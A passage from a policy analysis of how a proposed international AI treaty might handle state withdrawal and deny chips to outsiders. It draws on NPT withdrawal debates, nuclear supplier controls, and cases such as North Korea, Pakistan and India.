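| Responsibility for breaches committed while a party | Answering for plutonium hidden from inspectors | Answering for a secret training run |
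| Continuing limits on goods obtained as a party | Keeping an imported reactor under inspection | Keeping imported chips under inspection |
| New limits triggered by leaving | Dismantling a reactor | Giving up large chip clusters |

### What general treaty law preserves

Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state no longer has to perform a treaty once its withdrawal takes effect. But withdrawal does not affect rights, obligations or legal situations that arose earlier from carrying out the treaty. A state that carried out a forbidden training run in March and left in June would still be responsible for the run. Under Article 43, the state must also still fulfil any duty it has under other international law, such as one imposed by a binding Security Council resolution.

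These rules do little to restrain a state after it leaves. A state that had broken the agreement with a training run could lawfully start an identical one the day after its exit. The other parties would have a legal claim over the first run, though they might have no way to enforce it.

Article 70 applies "unless the treaty otherwise provides", so negotiators can include duties that continue after a state withdraws. A state that joined such a treaty would have consented to those duties in advance. The NPT contains no such duties.

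### Nuclear proposals after North Korea's exit

The omission has a serious practical effect. Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's safeguards work when North Korea left the NPT, points out in *Securing Irreversible IAEA Safeguards to Close The Next NPT Loophole* (2015) that a member's comprehensive safeguards lapse automatically when it leaves the treaty. If Iran withdrew, it could lawfully end safeguards inspections even at plants it built as a member.

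After 2003, several governments proposed ways to close the gap. Bunn and Rhinelander describe two proposals from 2004. France wanted the Security Council to bar a departing state from using the nuclear materials, facilities and technology it had acquired from others as a member, and wanted the state to return them. Germany wanted all equipment, technology and know-how a state had obtained through membership to stay under safeguards and in peaceful use forever.

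The European Union's *Withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2005) went further and would have kept all of a state's peaceful nuclear facilities under safeguards, including those the state had developed itself. The state would have had to freeze foreign-supplied equipment and then dismantle or return it under IAEA control, with preparations starting as soon as the state gave notice. Any notice would also have gone to the Security Council as an urgent matter, and the Council would have considered a special inspection.

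Christopher Ford's *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* describes two later proposals. In 2008 the United States and South Korea called on all countries to stop nuclear cooperation with any state that left. Goldschmidt's *Dealing Preventively with NPT Withdrawal* (2020) then argued that since nobody can deny states the right to leave, governments should agree in advance on measures to dissuade them.

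Goldschmidt wanted the Security Council to adopt a binding resolution that applied to every country. As Ford explains, it would define any announcement of withdrawal as a threat to international peace, so that the Council could impose consequences as soon as the exit took effect. A narrower version would cover only states that the IAEA had already found to be violating their safeguards obligations. Either version would settle in advance whether a covered withdrawal threatens international peace, but the Council would apparently still have to vote on the consequences, and a permanent member could veto them.

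North Korea's case shows why it matters whether such rules cover equipment a state built itself. Bunn and Rhinelander doubt that France's proposal would have taken much from North Korea. Soviet nuclear help had begun in the 1950s, decades before the country joined the treaty. Its plutonium came from a reactor copied from a British one whose design was public, and the uranium probably came mostly from North Korean mines. A duty to return foreign goods would have left that reactor in place, whereas the European Union's broader rule would have kept it under safeguards.

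An AI agreement would face the same problem. A duty to return imported chips would cover Nvidia chips in China but not the chips Huawei makes there, and it would not recover know-how.

### What Resolution 1887 required

The Security Council took up some of these ideas in September 2009, at a summit that President Obama chaired. The United Nations' *Historic Summit of Security Council Pledges Support for Progress on Stalled Efforts* (2009) gives the full text of Resolution 1887, which the Council adopted unanimously. Its wording on withdrawal was cautious:

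| Subject | What the resolution did |
|---|---|
| Notices of withdrawal | The Council undertook to address any notice "without delay" |
| Past breaches | The Council affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving |
| Return of goods | The Council encouraged suppliers to secure a right to demand materials and equipment back |
| Lasting safeguards | The Council urged suppliers to make continued safeguards on their exports a condition of sale |

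The Council therefore promised to discuss a withdrawal but did not commit to any penalty. It restated existing law on past breaches and left suppliers free to ignore its advice on exports. The two export clauses also covered only supplied goods and nuclear material made with them, so they would again not have covered a reactor that a state had built from its own resources.

Ford, a senior US State Department official for nonproliferation until January 2021, calls the global effort to discourage future withdrawals "all but nonexistent". The sole exception was Resolution 1887, which he describes as non-binding. Governments disagreed about whether North Korea was still a party to the NPT, so the organisers of NPT conferences kept its nameplate behind the chair's desk to avoid implying an answer by displaying or discarding it.

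In Ford's account, Iran opposed tougher rules because it wanted to remain free to leave. Russia and China tolerated the spread of nuclear weapons when it mainly threatened the United States and its allies. Many states in the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, already thought the treaty unfair because five members could keep their weapons. They saw any obstacle to leaving as a further injustice.

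Ford is not a neutral judge of Russia and China, but also sees a principled objection to blocking every withdrawal. States ratified a treaty that expressly lets them leave, and it would be odd to change the terms afterwards. A democracy might also have a good reason to leave if its allies had abandoned it and a nuclear-armed neighbour threatened to invade.

Little seems to have changed since. The Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024) still raised the subject on behalf of eleven countries, including Australia, Canada and Sweden. The United Nations expected the 2026 NPT review conference to consider measures on withdrawal. But the conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed final document, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The United States insisted on language faulting Iran, which Iran refused to accept.

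Ford proposes instead that willing governments act without the Security Council. They could put return clauses into their nuclear supply contracts and pass laws that automatically impose sanctions on a violator that leaves. This is less ambitious than Goldschmidt's plan but much easier to start, because a supplier needs only the buyer's agreement. Governments could put similar clauses into chip sales before any AI treaty exists.

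The nuclear record is strong evidence that states resist new exit duties after joining a treaty, but weaker evidence that they would resist duties included from the start. An AI agreement could avoid the objection that exit duties change the terms by including them in the original text, though some governments might then refuse to join.

### Article XV of the MIRI draft, step by step

The MIRI draft includes such duties from the start. Under Article XV, a state would leave as follows:

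1. The state decides that it meets the test for leaving, which the draft copies from the NPT, and gives the Coalition Technical Body a year's notice. Unlike the NPT, the article does not make it state its reasons or notify the Security Council.
2. During that year, it helps the technical body and the members of the Executive Council certify that it will be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves.
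3. Under their supervision, it removes its covered chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment from its territory and hands them to someone the council approves. Otherwise it must permanently disable them.
4. After it has left, it remains exposed to the draft's protective measures, including military action as a last resort, if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

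The closest parallel to the duties in the second and third steps is probably the European Union's 2005 plan to freeze and dismantle nuclear equipment, which the NPT's members never adopted.

Scher and colleagues cite the UN's 2006 sanctions on North Korea, imposed three years after it announced its withdrawal from the NPT, as a precedent for the fourth step. This precedent doesn't fully support the draft, because the Security Council's power to impose those sanctions came from the UN Charter, not the NPT. The members of an AI agreement would have only the authority over a former party that it had accepted when it joined.

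The draft also has a timing gap. A withdrawing state must give up its chips during the notice year, while it is still a party. Refusing would be a breach, but Article XV does not say that it would delay the withdrawal. After 12 months, the state could argue that it was free to keep the chips and was responsible only for having refused to surrender them. Negotiators could close this gap by letting a withdrawal take effect only once inspectors had certified that the chips were removed. The inspectors would need to come from an independent body, because otherwise a rival could keep a state in the agreement by refusing to certify the removal.

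Another difficulty arises if a state revokes its notice, which Article 68 of the Vienna Convention allows at any time before the withdrawal takes effect. Article XV does not specify whether the state would then get its chips back, and any it had destroyed could not be returned. A government might therefore delay the removal for as long as possible in case it decided to stay.

### Would a departing state comply?

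A state that leaves in order to race has the least reason to give up its chips. Suppose that refusing carries a 50 per cent chance of a response that would do the state 40 units of harm, so the expected harm is 20. A government that leaves because it resents inspections might value its chips at 10 and hand them over, while one that wants to build superintelligence might value them at 60 and keep them. The second government would keep them even if the response were certain, because 40 is still less than 60.

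The duties would therefore work best on the states that worry the others least. They could still be useful, because a state's refusal to cooperate would reveal a dangerous withdrawal months before it took effect. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to make effective, since sanctions did not stop North Korea.

The United States or China may never accept such terms. At 2025 prices, the chips in one data centre with 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion. If either country left, it would have to give up all such data centres and its advanced chip-making equipment. The Executive Council decides by consensus, so a departing United States would have to get China's approval for whoever took its chips, or disable them. A president would find it very hard to defend those terms before the Senate.

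The draft makes no exception for a state with a good reason to leave. If China secretly broke the agreement and the United States decided to leave in response, the United States would still have to dismantle its own clusters first. It would probably prefer to keep its chips and suspend the treaty over China's breach, which general treaty law may allow.

Scher and colleagues reply that governments outside the agreement would not have the freedom they have today. They imagine a world in which leaders already fear superintelligence and members prevent outsiders from acquiring AI infrastructure. A member could use chips to run existing AI models, but a state that left would give up its right to that infrastructure and risk having any dangerous project disrupted. In a separate article, MIRI argues that a coalition could make such an agreement work without every country joining if it controlled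 advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

This reply is convincing for a country that imports its chips. Such a country would lose useful technology by leaving and gain little, because it could not build frontier AI alone. The reply is much weaker for a founder, because the coalition would lose much of its control over chip supply if that founder left. If the United States left, it would take Nvidia with it, and if China left, it would keep its own chipmakers. Either could also use the chips it already had, and a training run may take only a few weeks.

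### Chips whose licences expire

Scher and colleagues mention three stronger designs, which they left out of the draft. Each would give other countries some physical control over a state's chips, so those countries would not have to rely on the state's cooperation.

The first is a licence that expires. Manufacturers would build a lock into every new AI chip that let it run only while several parties approved. Each approving party could sign a digital licence with an end date, and the chip would check the signatures before continuing. If a state left, the others would stop signing and its chips would shut down when the current licence ran out. Disconnecting the chips from the outside world would not help the state, because they would then receive no renewal.

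The length of the licence would determine how much training a state could finish after the last renewal. The table uses the earlier assumption that an H100 achieves 40 per cent of its top speed.

| Licence length | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
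| 1 day | 3.5 × 10²² FLOP | 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

A state with 100,000 chips could pass the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP even on a one-day licence. If danger began only at 10²⁷ FLOP, a 30-day licence would be short enough to keep a cluster of that size below that level. Short licences would also make hospitals and businesses that used AI depend on constant renewals, and a technical fault or a diplomatic quarrel could interrupt their work.

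The number of signatures required to keep chips running also matters. If one were enough, a departing state could sign for itself. If every party had to sign, any of them could shut down everyone's chips by refusing. An agreement with five signatories could require three signatures, so that a departing state would need two allies to keep its chips running, as would a hostile party trying to stop them. With only the two founders, both would have to sign, and either could threaten to shut down the other's chips by refusing.

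Tamper-resistant chip controls and remote licensing were not ready in 2026. Scher and colleagues list both among the subjects that still need research and development, and their draft initially relies on inspectors with physical access to the chips. Finke, writing in 2026, hopes for a system in which parties hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, but assumes they will not have one. Without it, Finke expects great powers to comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputations.

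Even a working lock would have little effect at first, because only new chips would have it. Strict limits on chip production would help keep breakout times long, but they would also slow the replacement of chips without locks. Parties would have to disable the old chips or inspect them closely for years.

The main security risk is theft of the signing keys. A thief could forge licences for a rogue project, or a saboteur could block renewals and shut down legitimate users. China would probably refuse locks designed by an American company unless its engineers could check them for hidden controls, and the United States would have the same concern about Chinese ones. Both would almost certainly want to exempt military chips, which would leave a large gap in the system's coverage.

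### Mutual shut-off

American and Chinese officials could instead install switches inside each other's covered clusters, allowing either country to permanently shut down the other's chips. Unlike an expiring licence, which stops a chip if nobody renews it, a switch works only if someone sends the command and the device receives it. A departing state could try to block the signal or remove the device. The switch would therefore have to disable the cluster when anyone tampered with it, which would make accidental shutdowns more likely.

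Shut-off devices might be easier to add to existing data centres than locks inside chips, but both still need development. Scher and colleagues say that such methods are either available or within reach "with a little technological investment". That seems optimistic for a device that has to withstand a government's attempts to defeat it in the government's own buildings.

A switch would also be an obvious target for hackers. The United States and Israel reportedly destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges with the Stuxnet cyberweapon in 2010, and a built-in shut-off would save an attacker much of that work. The switches could make a crisis more dangerous too, because a government that feared the other was about to disable its data centres permanently would have a reason to act first. Military and intelligence agencies in both countries would probably refuse, and so would companies that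 could lose billions of dollars of equipment through a mistake. Smaller members might object that only the two founders held switches.

### Hosting chips in third countries

Parties could also put important AI infrastructure in other countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. This option needs the least new technology, since companies already know how to build data centres and let customers use them remotely. The obstacles are land, power, construction time and the choice of hosts.

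The arrangement would expose a state's data and AI models to the host and make the host a target for espionage, pressure or attack. The host could also seize the chips for its own use. A large cluster could exceed the draft's ceiling within hours, so the parties would need to divide the chips among several hosts or let inspectors control access to them.

Neither the United States nor China is likely to move its military computing abroad, and both would hesitate to let a foreign government hold the machines that their largest companies depend on. Some possible hosts would also refuse because they fear having to choose between the two in a crisis. Smaller members that already rent foreign computing power would give up much less. For them, an agreement could rely on third-country hosting from the start and add expiring licences later if the locks proved secure.

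## Withholding nuclear supplies from states outside the rules

Supply denial is the refusal to sell or lend a state the materials, equipment or know-how it needs for a restricted activity. It does not require the target state's consent, so suppliers can use it even against a state that has left a treaty and refuses to hand over the equipment it already has.

General economic sanctions, such as cutting aid or banning a country's exports, penalise a government for pursuing a policy, whereas supply denial removes the means of carrying it out. Jacob (2023), in a dissertation on Iraq, Taiwan, Libya and Iran, similarly distinguishes sanctions that limit a nuclear programme's resources from those that change a government's motives. A government willing to bear any economic harm can ignore general sanctions, but it still has to get a uranium enrichment plant from somewhere. Supply denial has little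 effect on a government that can build its own plant, though general sanctions may still hurt it.

In practice governments mix the two. In 1976 and 1977 the US Congress passed laws that threatened to cut off aid to countries trading in enrichment or reprocessing technology without meeting certain conditions. (Reprocessing is the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel.) This makes it hard to tell which tool was responsible when a country gives up trying to build a bomb.

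### How the supplier rules grew

Article III.2 of the NPT bars parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment designed to process or produce it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under IAEA safeguards. The treaty counts only countries that tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, so the rule also covers sales to India, Israel and Pakistan, which have never joined the treaty. The article allows trade with non-parties as long as it meets the safeguards condition.

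The article does not list the equipment it covers. An informal group of supplier governments began meeting in 1971 under a Swiss official, Claude Zangger, to agree on a list. The group, known as the Zangger Committee, published the list in 1974. It is called the "trigger list" because exporting anything on it triggers the safeguards requirement.

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. Its plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States. The main suppliers responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which began meeting in London in 1975. It included France, a major exporter that did not join the NPT until 1992. The group's guidelines, published in 1978, urged restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. Members decide by consensus. The guidelines are not legally binding, and each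 government applies them through its own export licences.

Under these rules, non-parties to the NPT had easier terms on safeguards than members without nuclear weapons. Those members had to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, but a non-party had to accept them only on what it bought, so it could run an uninspected home-built reactor alongside an inspected foreign one.

The group then held no full meetings until 1991, when inspectors in Iraq learned how much of the country's secret nuclear programme relied on ordinary industrial imports. In 1992 the members began to control such "dual-use" goods. They also agreed to sell reactors and other trigger-list items only to states that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activity, with exceptions for existing contracts and safety emergencies.

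| Year | Step | What a non-party had to accept to buy a reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | The NPT enters into force | Safeguards on the nuclear material in that reactor |
| 1974 | Zangger Committee's trigger list | The same, with an agreed list of equipment |
| 1978 | Suppliers Group guidelines | Physical security as well |
| 1992 | Full-scope safeguards rule | Safeguards on all its nuclear activity |

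The suppliers therefore took 22 years to close the gap between members and non-parties, and by then India, Israel and Pakistan had nuclear weapons.

### What members get in return

Article IV of the NPT recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to help one another use it. Withholding supplies from non-parties makes this promise a stronger reason to join, because membership then brings access to technology that outsiders cannot easily buy.

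Critics say the promise also helps states that want weapons. The political scientist Nicholas Miller lays out their case in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), quoting two who call Article IV a "giant loophole". An energy programme trains nuclear scientists, may provide plutonium or enriched uranium, and can create a nuclear bureaucracy that lobbies for a bomb. It also gives a government an innocent reason to buy sensitive equipment, as Iran's programme did.

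Miller nevertheless finds that states with nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely than other states to seek weapons, or to acquire them if they tried. Miller suggests that this is because foreign purchases, visible reactors and safeguards make a hidden weapons programme easier to spot, and because a country with an energy programme has more to lose from sanctions. If so, selling nuclear supplies gives suppliers leverage, because they can later withhold them.

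The finding does not prove that energy programmes are harmless, because so few countries have ever sought nuclear weapons that a real but moderate effect could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

### Does foreign help produce bombs?

Withholding nuclear supplies is useful only if imports affect which states get the bomb. Kroenig tested whether they do in *Importing the Bomb* (2009), using data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. Kroenig counted help as "sensitive" if a state received a weapon design or help building a bomb, a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help building an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Ordinary reactors and scientific exchanges did not count.

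Kroenig uses a hazard model, which estimates how much each factor changes the chance that a state without the bomb will acquire it in a given year. The main estimate for sensitive help is a coefficient of 2.093, which means that a state that had received such help was about 8.1 times (e^2.093) as likely to acquire the bomb as an otherwise similar state that had not. Among the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, a state that had received help was about 4.4 times as likely to acquire the bomb as one that had not.

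The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The standard error of 0.641 implies a 95 per cent range from about 2.3 to 28 times. Only nine countries acquired the bomb in the period, and only three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive help. Dropping any one of the three did not change the basic result, which is reassuring with so few cases.

States that badly want a bomb may also be more likely to seek help. Kroenig tried to correct for this by matching recipients with non-recipients that had similar wealth, rivalries, alliances and other traits. This raised the estimated increase to more than 1,200 per cent. But he could not match states on how determined their governments were to get a bomb, because the data did not include it.

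Six of the nine countries built their bombs without sensitive help, so withholding it cannot guarantee that a country will not build one. Kroenig also lists twelve countries that received such help up to 2000, and eight of them, including Japan, Brazil and Algeria, still have no nuclear weapons. A country's own industry seems to matter more, and suppliers have no obvious way to withhold that. Passing a basic threshold of steel production and electricity capacity raised the risk by 2,986 per cent.

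*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It concluded that peaceful nuclear assistance made countries more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying research reactors raised the risk.

Fuhrmann counts cooperation agreements, which a country can sign without ever generating nuclear power, while Miller looks at countries that operate or are building power reactors. Their results seem to contradict each other, but both could be right if early cooperation with little monitoring is riskier than a large, heavily inspected energy programme. In that case, suppliers should worry at least as much about laboratories and training as about power stations.

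### Programmes that never started

Miller's best-known argument concerns sanctions rather than supply. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) starts from the puzzle that American sanctions have rarely stopped a running nuclear weapons programme, yet far fewer countries have started one since the United States made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s. According to a Brown University profile, *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since.

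Miller argues that governments consider the likely punishment before they start a nuclear weapons program, and that those dependent on American trade, aid or troops decide not to try. Sanctions usually fail against the governments that go ahead because they either depend little on the United States or want the bomb badly enough to accept the punishment.

Suppose that 20 governments are tempted to build nuclear weapons. Twelve depend on the United States, and the threat of sanctions deters them from starting. The other eight start programmes, and sanctions stop one of them. Counting only the governments that started programmes would give a success rate of one in eight (12.5 per cent), even though sanctions or the threat of them stopped 13 of the 20 (65 per cent).

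In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a published debate on Miller's later book, Fuhrmann notes that sanctions succeeded in only three of 22 cases once a weapons programme had begun. They could still work if a government had underestimated the risk of being sanctioned. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, began their programmes before Congress passed its sanctions laws, and both gave them up under American pressure.

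The record would look the same if those twelve governments had never wanted a bomb, because nobody can count programmes that did not start. Miller addresses this by comparing countries that depended heavily on the United States with those that did not, before and after the policy changed, in a sample covering 1950 to 2000. Dependent countries became less likely to seek weapons after the change. This is good evidence that something about dependence on the United States began to matter in the late 1970s, but other things changed at about the same time. The NPT had entered into force in 1970, and the Suppliers Group had just begun work.

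Miller doubts that supply controls explain the fall in new nuclear weapons programmes. The Soviet Union, Japan and the main European exporters all belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so its controls should have held back America's friends and enemies alike. Yet the decline was mostly among America's friends. Miller infers that export controls do little unless someone also threatens to punish violations.

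The historian Jayita Sarkar, another contributor to Saunders and colleagues' roundtable, thinks American policy looks much weaker once one considers suppliers. In the 1970s and 1980s the United States struggled to restrain exporters, including its own allies, and it made exceptions when other interests took priority. Miller replies that the effort eventually worked. Before 1980, European allies exported enrichment or reprocessing technology to Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil and Egypt. Since then, there has been no clear case of a European government sponsoring such a transfer.

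This change in European behaviour is probably the best evidence that governments can establish supply denial where none existed. It does not show how many bombs the denial prevented. Miller's statistics measure the consequences states face for proliferating, not their access to the means, so they are weak support for relying on export controls alone.

### Why rivals enforced the rules together

Denying nuclear supplies to a determined buyer requires every important supplier to cooperate, even those that are enemies of each other. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) explain why the United States and the Soviet Union did so during the Cold War. If the United States let its allies have nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would let its own allies have them too. Neither would gain much over the other, and both would lose influence over allies that could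 now defend themselves.

Suppose, for illustration, that when a superpower arms an ally, it gains 3 units and its rival loses 5. If both arm an ally, each ends up 2 units worse off than if neither had. Each is still tempted to arm an ally first, so each needs to see that the other is holding back.

Enforcement also has to be worth the effort. Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers could coerce a few resisters only because most countries complied willingly under the NPT's bargain. If a superpower gained 20 units from a working treaty and lost 4 for each resister it coerced, it could coerce up to five countries without a net loss, but not ten. The promise of peaceful technology helps keep the number of resisters small. Peh and Park add that inspections make enforcement easier by identifying violators for the enforcers.

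To test the theory, Coe and Vaynman assembled data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply with the NPT. The data supported the theory's predictions. They are good evidence of how the superpowers behaved, but weaker evidence that this behaviour caused other countries to abstain, because of the same problem of unseen programmes.

Scholars also dispute the history. Coe and Vaynman think Washington learned from the French bomb that an ally with nuclear weapons becomes harder to control. Miller credits China's 1964 test, which convinced American officials that one new nuclear power would lead to others. If Miller is right, fear of further proliferation could be enough to make rivals cooperate even if they cared little about controlling their allies. The theory is encouraging for an AI agreement in either version, because it means the United States and China could see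 a shared interest in keeping other states out without trusting each other.

### Pakistan and the Khan network

Pakistan shows what happens when one capable supplier does not share that interest. In the 1970s it arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France, but France withdrew under American pressure in 1978. This denial of supply succeeded, and it pushed Pakistan towards enriching uranium instead. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, had worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to the European enrichment company Urenco. He went home in 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of the firms that made the parts. Pakistan then bought many components from European companies, when export lists covered whole plants much better than separate parts.

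China supplied what Pakistan still lacked. Kroenig records that between 1981 and 1986 China gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design. Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was fully working, which spared Pakistan much of the trial and error that causes newcomers to fail. Ford cites two American weapons scientists who report evidence that China tested a device for Pakistan in 1990.

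American sanctions also failed to stop Pakistan's nuclear programme. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help and resumed military aid despite the programme. Pakistan had probably assembled its first weapon by 1990, and it tested openly in 1998.

Pakistan had also become a supplier. From 1987 to 2002, Khan's network provided enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and a weapon design to Libya. The network used brokers and workshops in several countries, so no single government's export office saw the whole order. In October 2003, Western governments diverted a Libya-bound ship carrying centrifuge parts, and Libya gave up its programme two months later. Khan confessed on television in February 2004. How much Pakistan's leaders had known remains disputed.

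The Soviet Union had helped China, China helped Pakistan, and Pakistan helped three more countries. A state that escapes supply denial can therefore weaken it for everyone, which makes early failures damaging. But not all the countries Pakistan helped succeeded. Libya never got a working enrichment plant. This supports an argument Kroenig attributes to Alexander Montgomery, that equipment is of limited use without practical skill gained through long experience.

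In *Exporting the Bomb* (2009), Kroenig finds that strategic position explains sensitive nuclear exports better than economic need does. Suppliers tend to help states that share an enemy with them, as China and Pakistan shared an enemy in India. Khan's sale to Libya fits this pattern poorly and looks much more like a business deal. Still, compensating a supplier for lost sales may not stop exports that it makes to weaken a rival.

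### India's exemption

India had prompted the creation of the Suppliers Group, and staying outside the NPT limited its nuclear power industry for decades. The 1992 rule blocked most new reactor sales to India, and a uranium shortage kept its power stations running well below capacity. These limits did not stop its weapons programme, which used home-built facilities and Indian uranium, and India tested again in 1998.

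In 2008 the United States persuaded the 45-member Suppliers Group to exempt India from the full-scope rule. India promised to separate its civilian and military facilities, put 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards, and continue its voluntary moratorium on testing. It did not have to join the NPT, give up its weapons, or stop making fissile material for more of them.

Supporters could argue that supply denial had already failed in its main purpose. India had possessed nuclear weapons for decades, so continuing to deny fuel to its power stations would not disarm it, while the deal brought more reactors under inspection. Critics could object that other countries had given up nuclear weapons to get the same trade. Imported fuel for civilian reactors also left India free to use more of its own uranium for bombs.

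Both arguments have merit, though the damage to the NPT has been smaller than it might have been, since no party has left over the exemption. The clearest harm was to the suppliers' unity. Pakistan wanted equal treatment and did not get it, but China kept building reactors there. China said an agreement made before it joined the group in 2004 covered the reactors, but several other members disputed this.

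India waited 34 years after its first nuclear test for its exemption. A small country might not have been able to wait that long, and probably no supplier would have fought so hard to exempt it. India offered a huge market and a counterweight to China. Any holdout that offered similar benefits could reasonably expect suppliers to drop their restrictions before it had to accept the rules.

### North Korea under UN sanctions

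North Korea is the hardest case for supply denial, because it needed little from abroad when the pressure began. According to the International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT*, the Soviet Union agreed in 1959 to supply a research reactor, which probably started up in 1967. By the early 1980s North Korea had its own uranium, trained scientists, and experience building nuclear facilities. By the middle of that decade it was running a plutonium reactor it had built itself.

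The UN banned nuclear supplies to North Korea only after the country's first nuclear test. Security Council Resolution 1718, adopted in October 2006, barred all countries from selling it listed nuclear and missile goods, heavy weapons and luxury goods. Resolution 1874, in 2009, created a panel of experts to investigate violations. As the tests continued, the Council relied more on economic pressure, and by the end of 2017 it had banned North Korea's exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles and capped its oil imports.

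North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests between 2009 and 2017 despite the sanctions. The sanctions may have slowed the programme or made it more expensive, but nobody can know how fast it would have gone without them. Outside supply could have mattered more for uranium than for plutonium. According to Kroenig, Pakistan began helping North Korea with uranium enrichment in 1997, well before the UN ban and in the middle of the freeze on plutonium production.

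Enforcement has since weakened. Ford says China sheltered North Korea from UN investigations into how it evaded sanctions. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel, while China abstained and the other 13 members voted in favour. The panel closed at the end of April. By then Russia was buying North Korean weapons in violation of the sanctions, so it had an obvious reason to want less scrutiny.

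The sanctions themselves remain in force, because the Council would have to vote to lift them. In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the reporting. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. The team can publish evidence without Russian or Chinese approval, but it has no UN mandate, and governments can dismiss its findings as the work of North Korea's opponents. These limits matter because Russia and China, the countries best placed to break the embargo, are not members.

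### When withholding supplies worked

Withholding nuclear supplies has worked best when there were few suppliers and they agreed, when the buyer depended on them, and when they acted before the buyer could produce what it needed at home.

| Country | Did the suppliers agree? | Did it depend on them? | Did they act before it could produce at home? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Yes, once France dropped a reprocessing sale | Heavily | Yes | Gave up its programme |
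| Taiwan | Mostly | Heavily | Yes | Gave up its programme |
| Pakistan | No, China helped | Partly | Partly | Built the bomb |
| India | Only after its first test | For power, much less for weapons | No | Built the bomb |
| North Korea | Not reliably | Very little | No | Built the bomb |

Denial succeeded with South Korea and Taiwan, but both also relied on the United States for their defence, so Washington could threaten far more than the loss of a reprocessing plant. The two cases show that denial can work alongside such threats, but not whether it would have worked without them.

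The conditions also affect one another. Suppliers agree most easily while few countries can make the goods, but that period ends as the technology spreads. Buyers can stay dependent longer if suppliers keep selling them finished products and fuel but withhold the facilities that make them. The NPT's bargain partly allows this, though members such as Iran insist that their right to peaceful technology includes enrichment.

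Even incomplete denial can delay a weapons programme. Kroenig describes how Iraq tried to enrich uranium from 1981 to 1991 with centrifuges, lasers and two chemical processes before settling on electromagnetic separation, and spent billions of dollars without producing a bomb. A proven design and a team of foreign technicians would have spared it much of that effort and expense. The delay was useful because a war and then inspectors ended the programme. Pakistan also lost time when France cancelled its plant, but China supplied what Pakistan still lacked before anyone else had found a way to stop the programme.

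## Withholding chips, cloud access and expertise from AI developers outside an agreement

Nuclear suppliers took 22 years to stop offering non-parties easier terms than members. Governments could probably cut off AI developers faster, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips. But those companies don't control the millions of chips already in data centres around the world, the fairly capable models that anyone can download, or the researchers who can move abroad.

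### Who holds each link in the chain

An AI chip starts as a design, which a factory etches onto silicon using machines that print tiny patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. A packaging plant then joins the processor to high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that feed it data quickly. TSMC dominates both fabrication and packaging. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, see no current alternative to TSMC at a similar scale.

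| Link | Who holds it | Could a coalition close it to non-parties? |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Mostly Nvidia and other US companies | Yes, except to countries that design their own chips |
| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC, in Taiwan | Yes, if Taiwan cooperates |
| Lithography machines | ASML, in the Netherlands | Yes for new machines, but not for those already sold |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Yes, if both governments agree |

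A coalition would need Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea as well as the United States and China, because any of the first three could weaken an embargo by continuing to sell. MIRI says China is trying to reproduce every link in the chip supply chain, but progress is slow because the hardware is complex. China already makes some AI chips on older ASML machines, so a ban on new machines would limit its output but not end it.

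Developers can also use front companies to get around a supply ban. In 2020 the United States barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei. But a teardown in 2024 found a TSMC-made processor inside a Huawei AI chip, apparently because another Chinese company had ordered it.

Koopmanschap and Barten would deal with such leaks by tracking every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. The coalition would normally keep chips and chip-making equipment under its control, and would halt production at any factory it could not track. They think this would be enough with today's technology, since in the worst case the coalition could stop production at a handful of plants. They assess only technical feasibility, not the legal and commercial obstacles, which would be severe for a measure that could shut down some of the world's most valuable factories.

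### New chips and the chips already abroad

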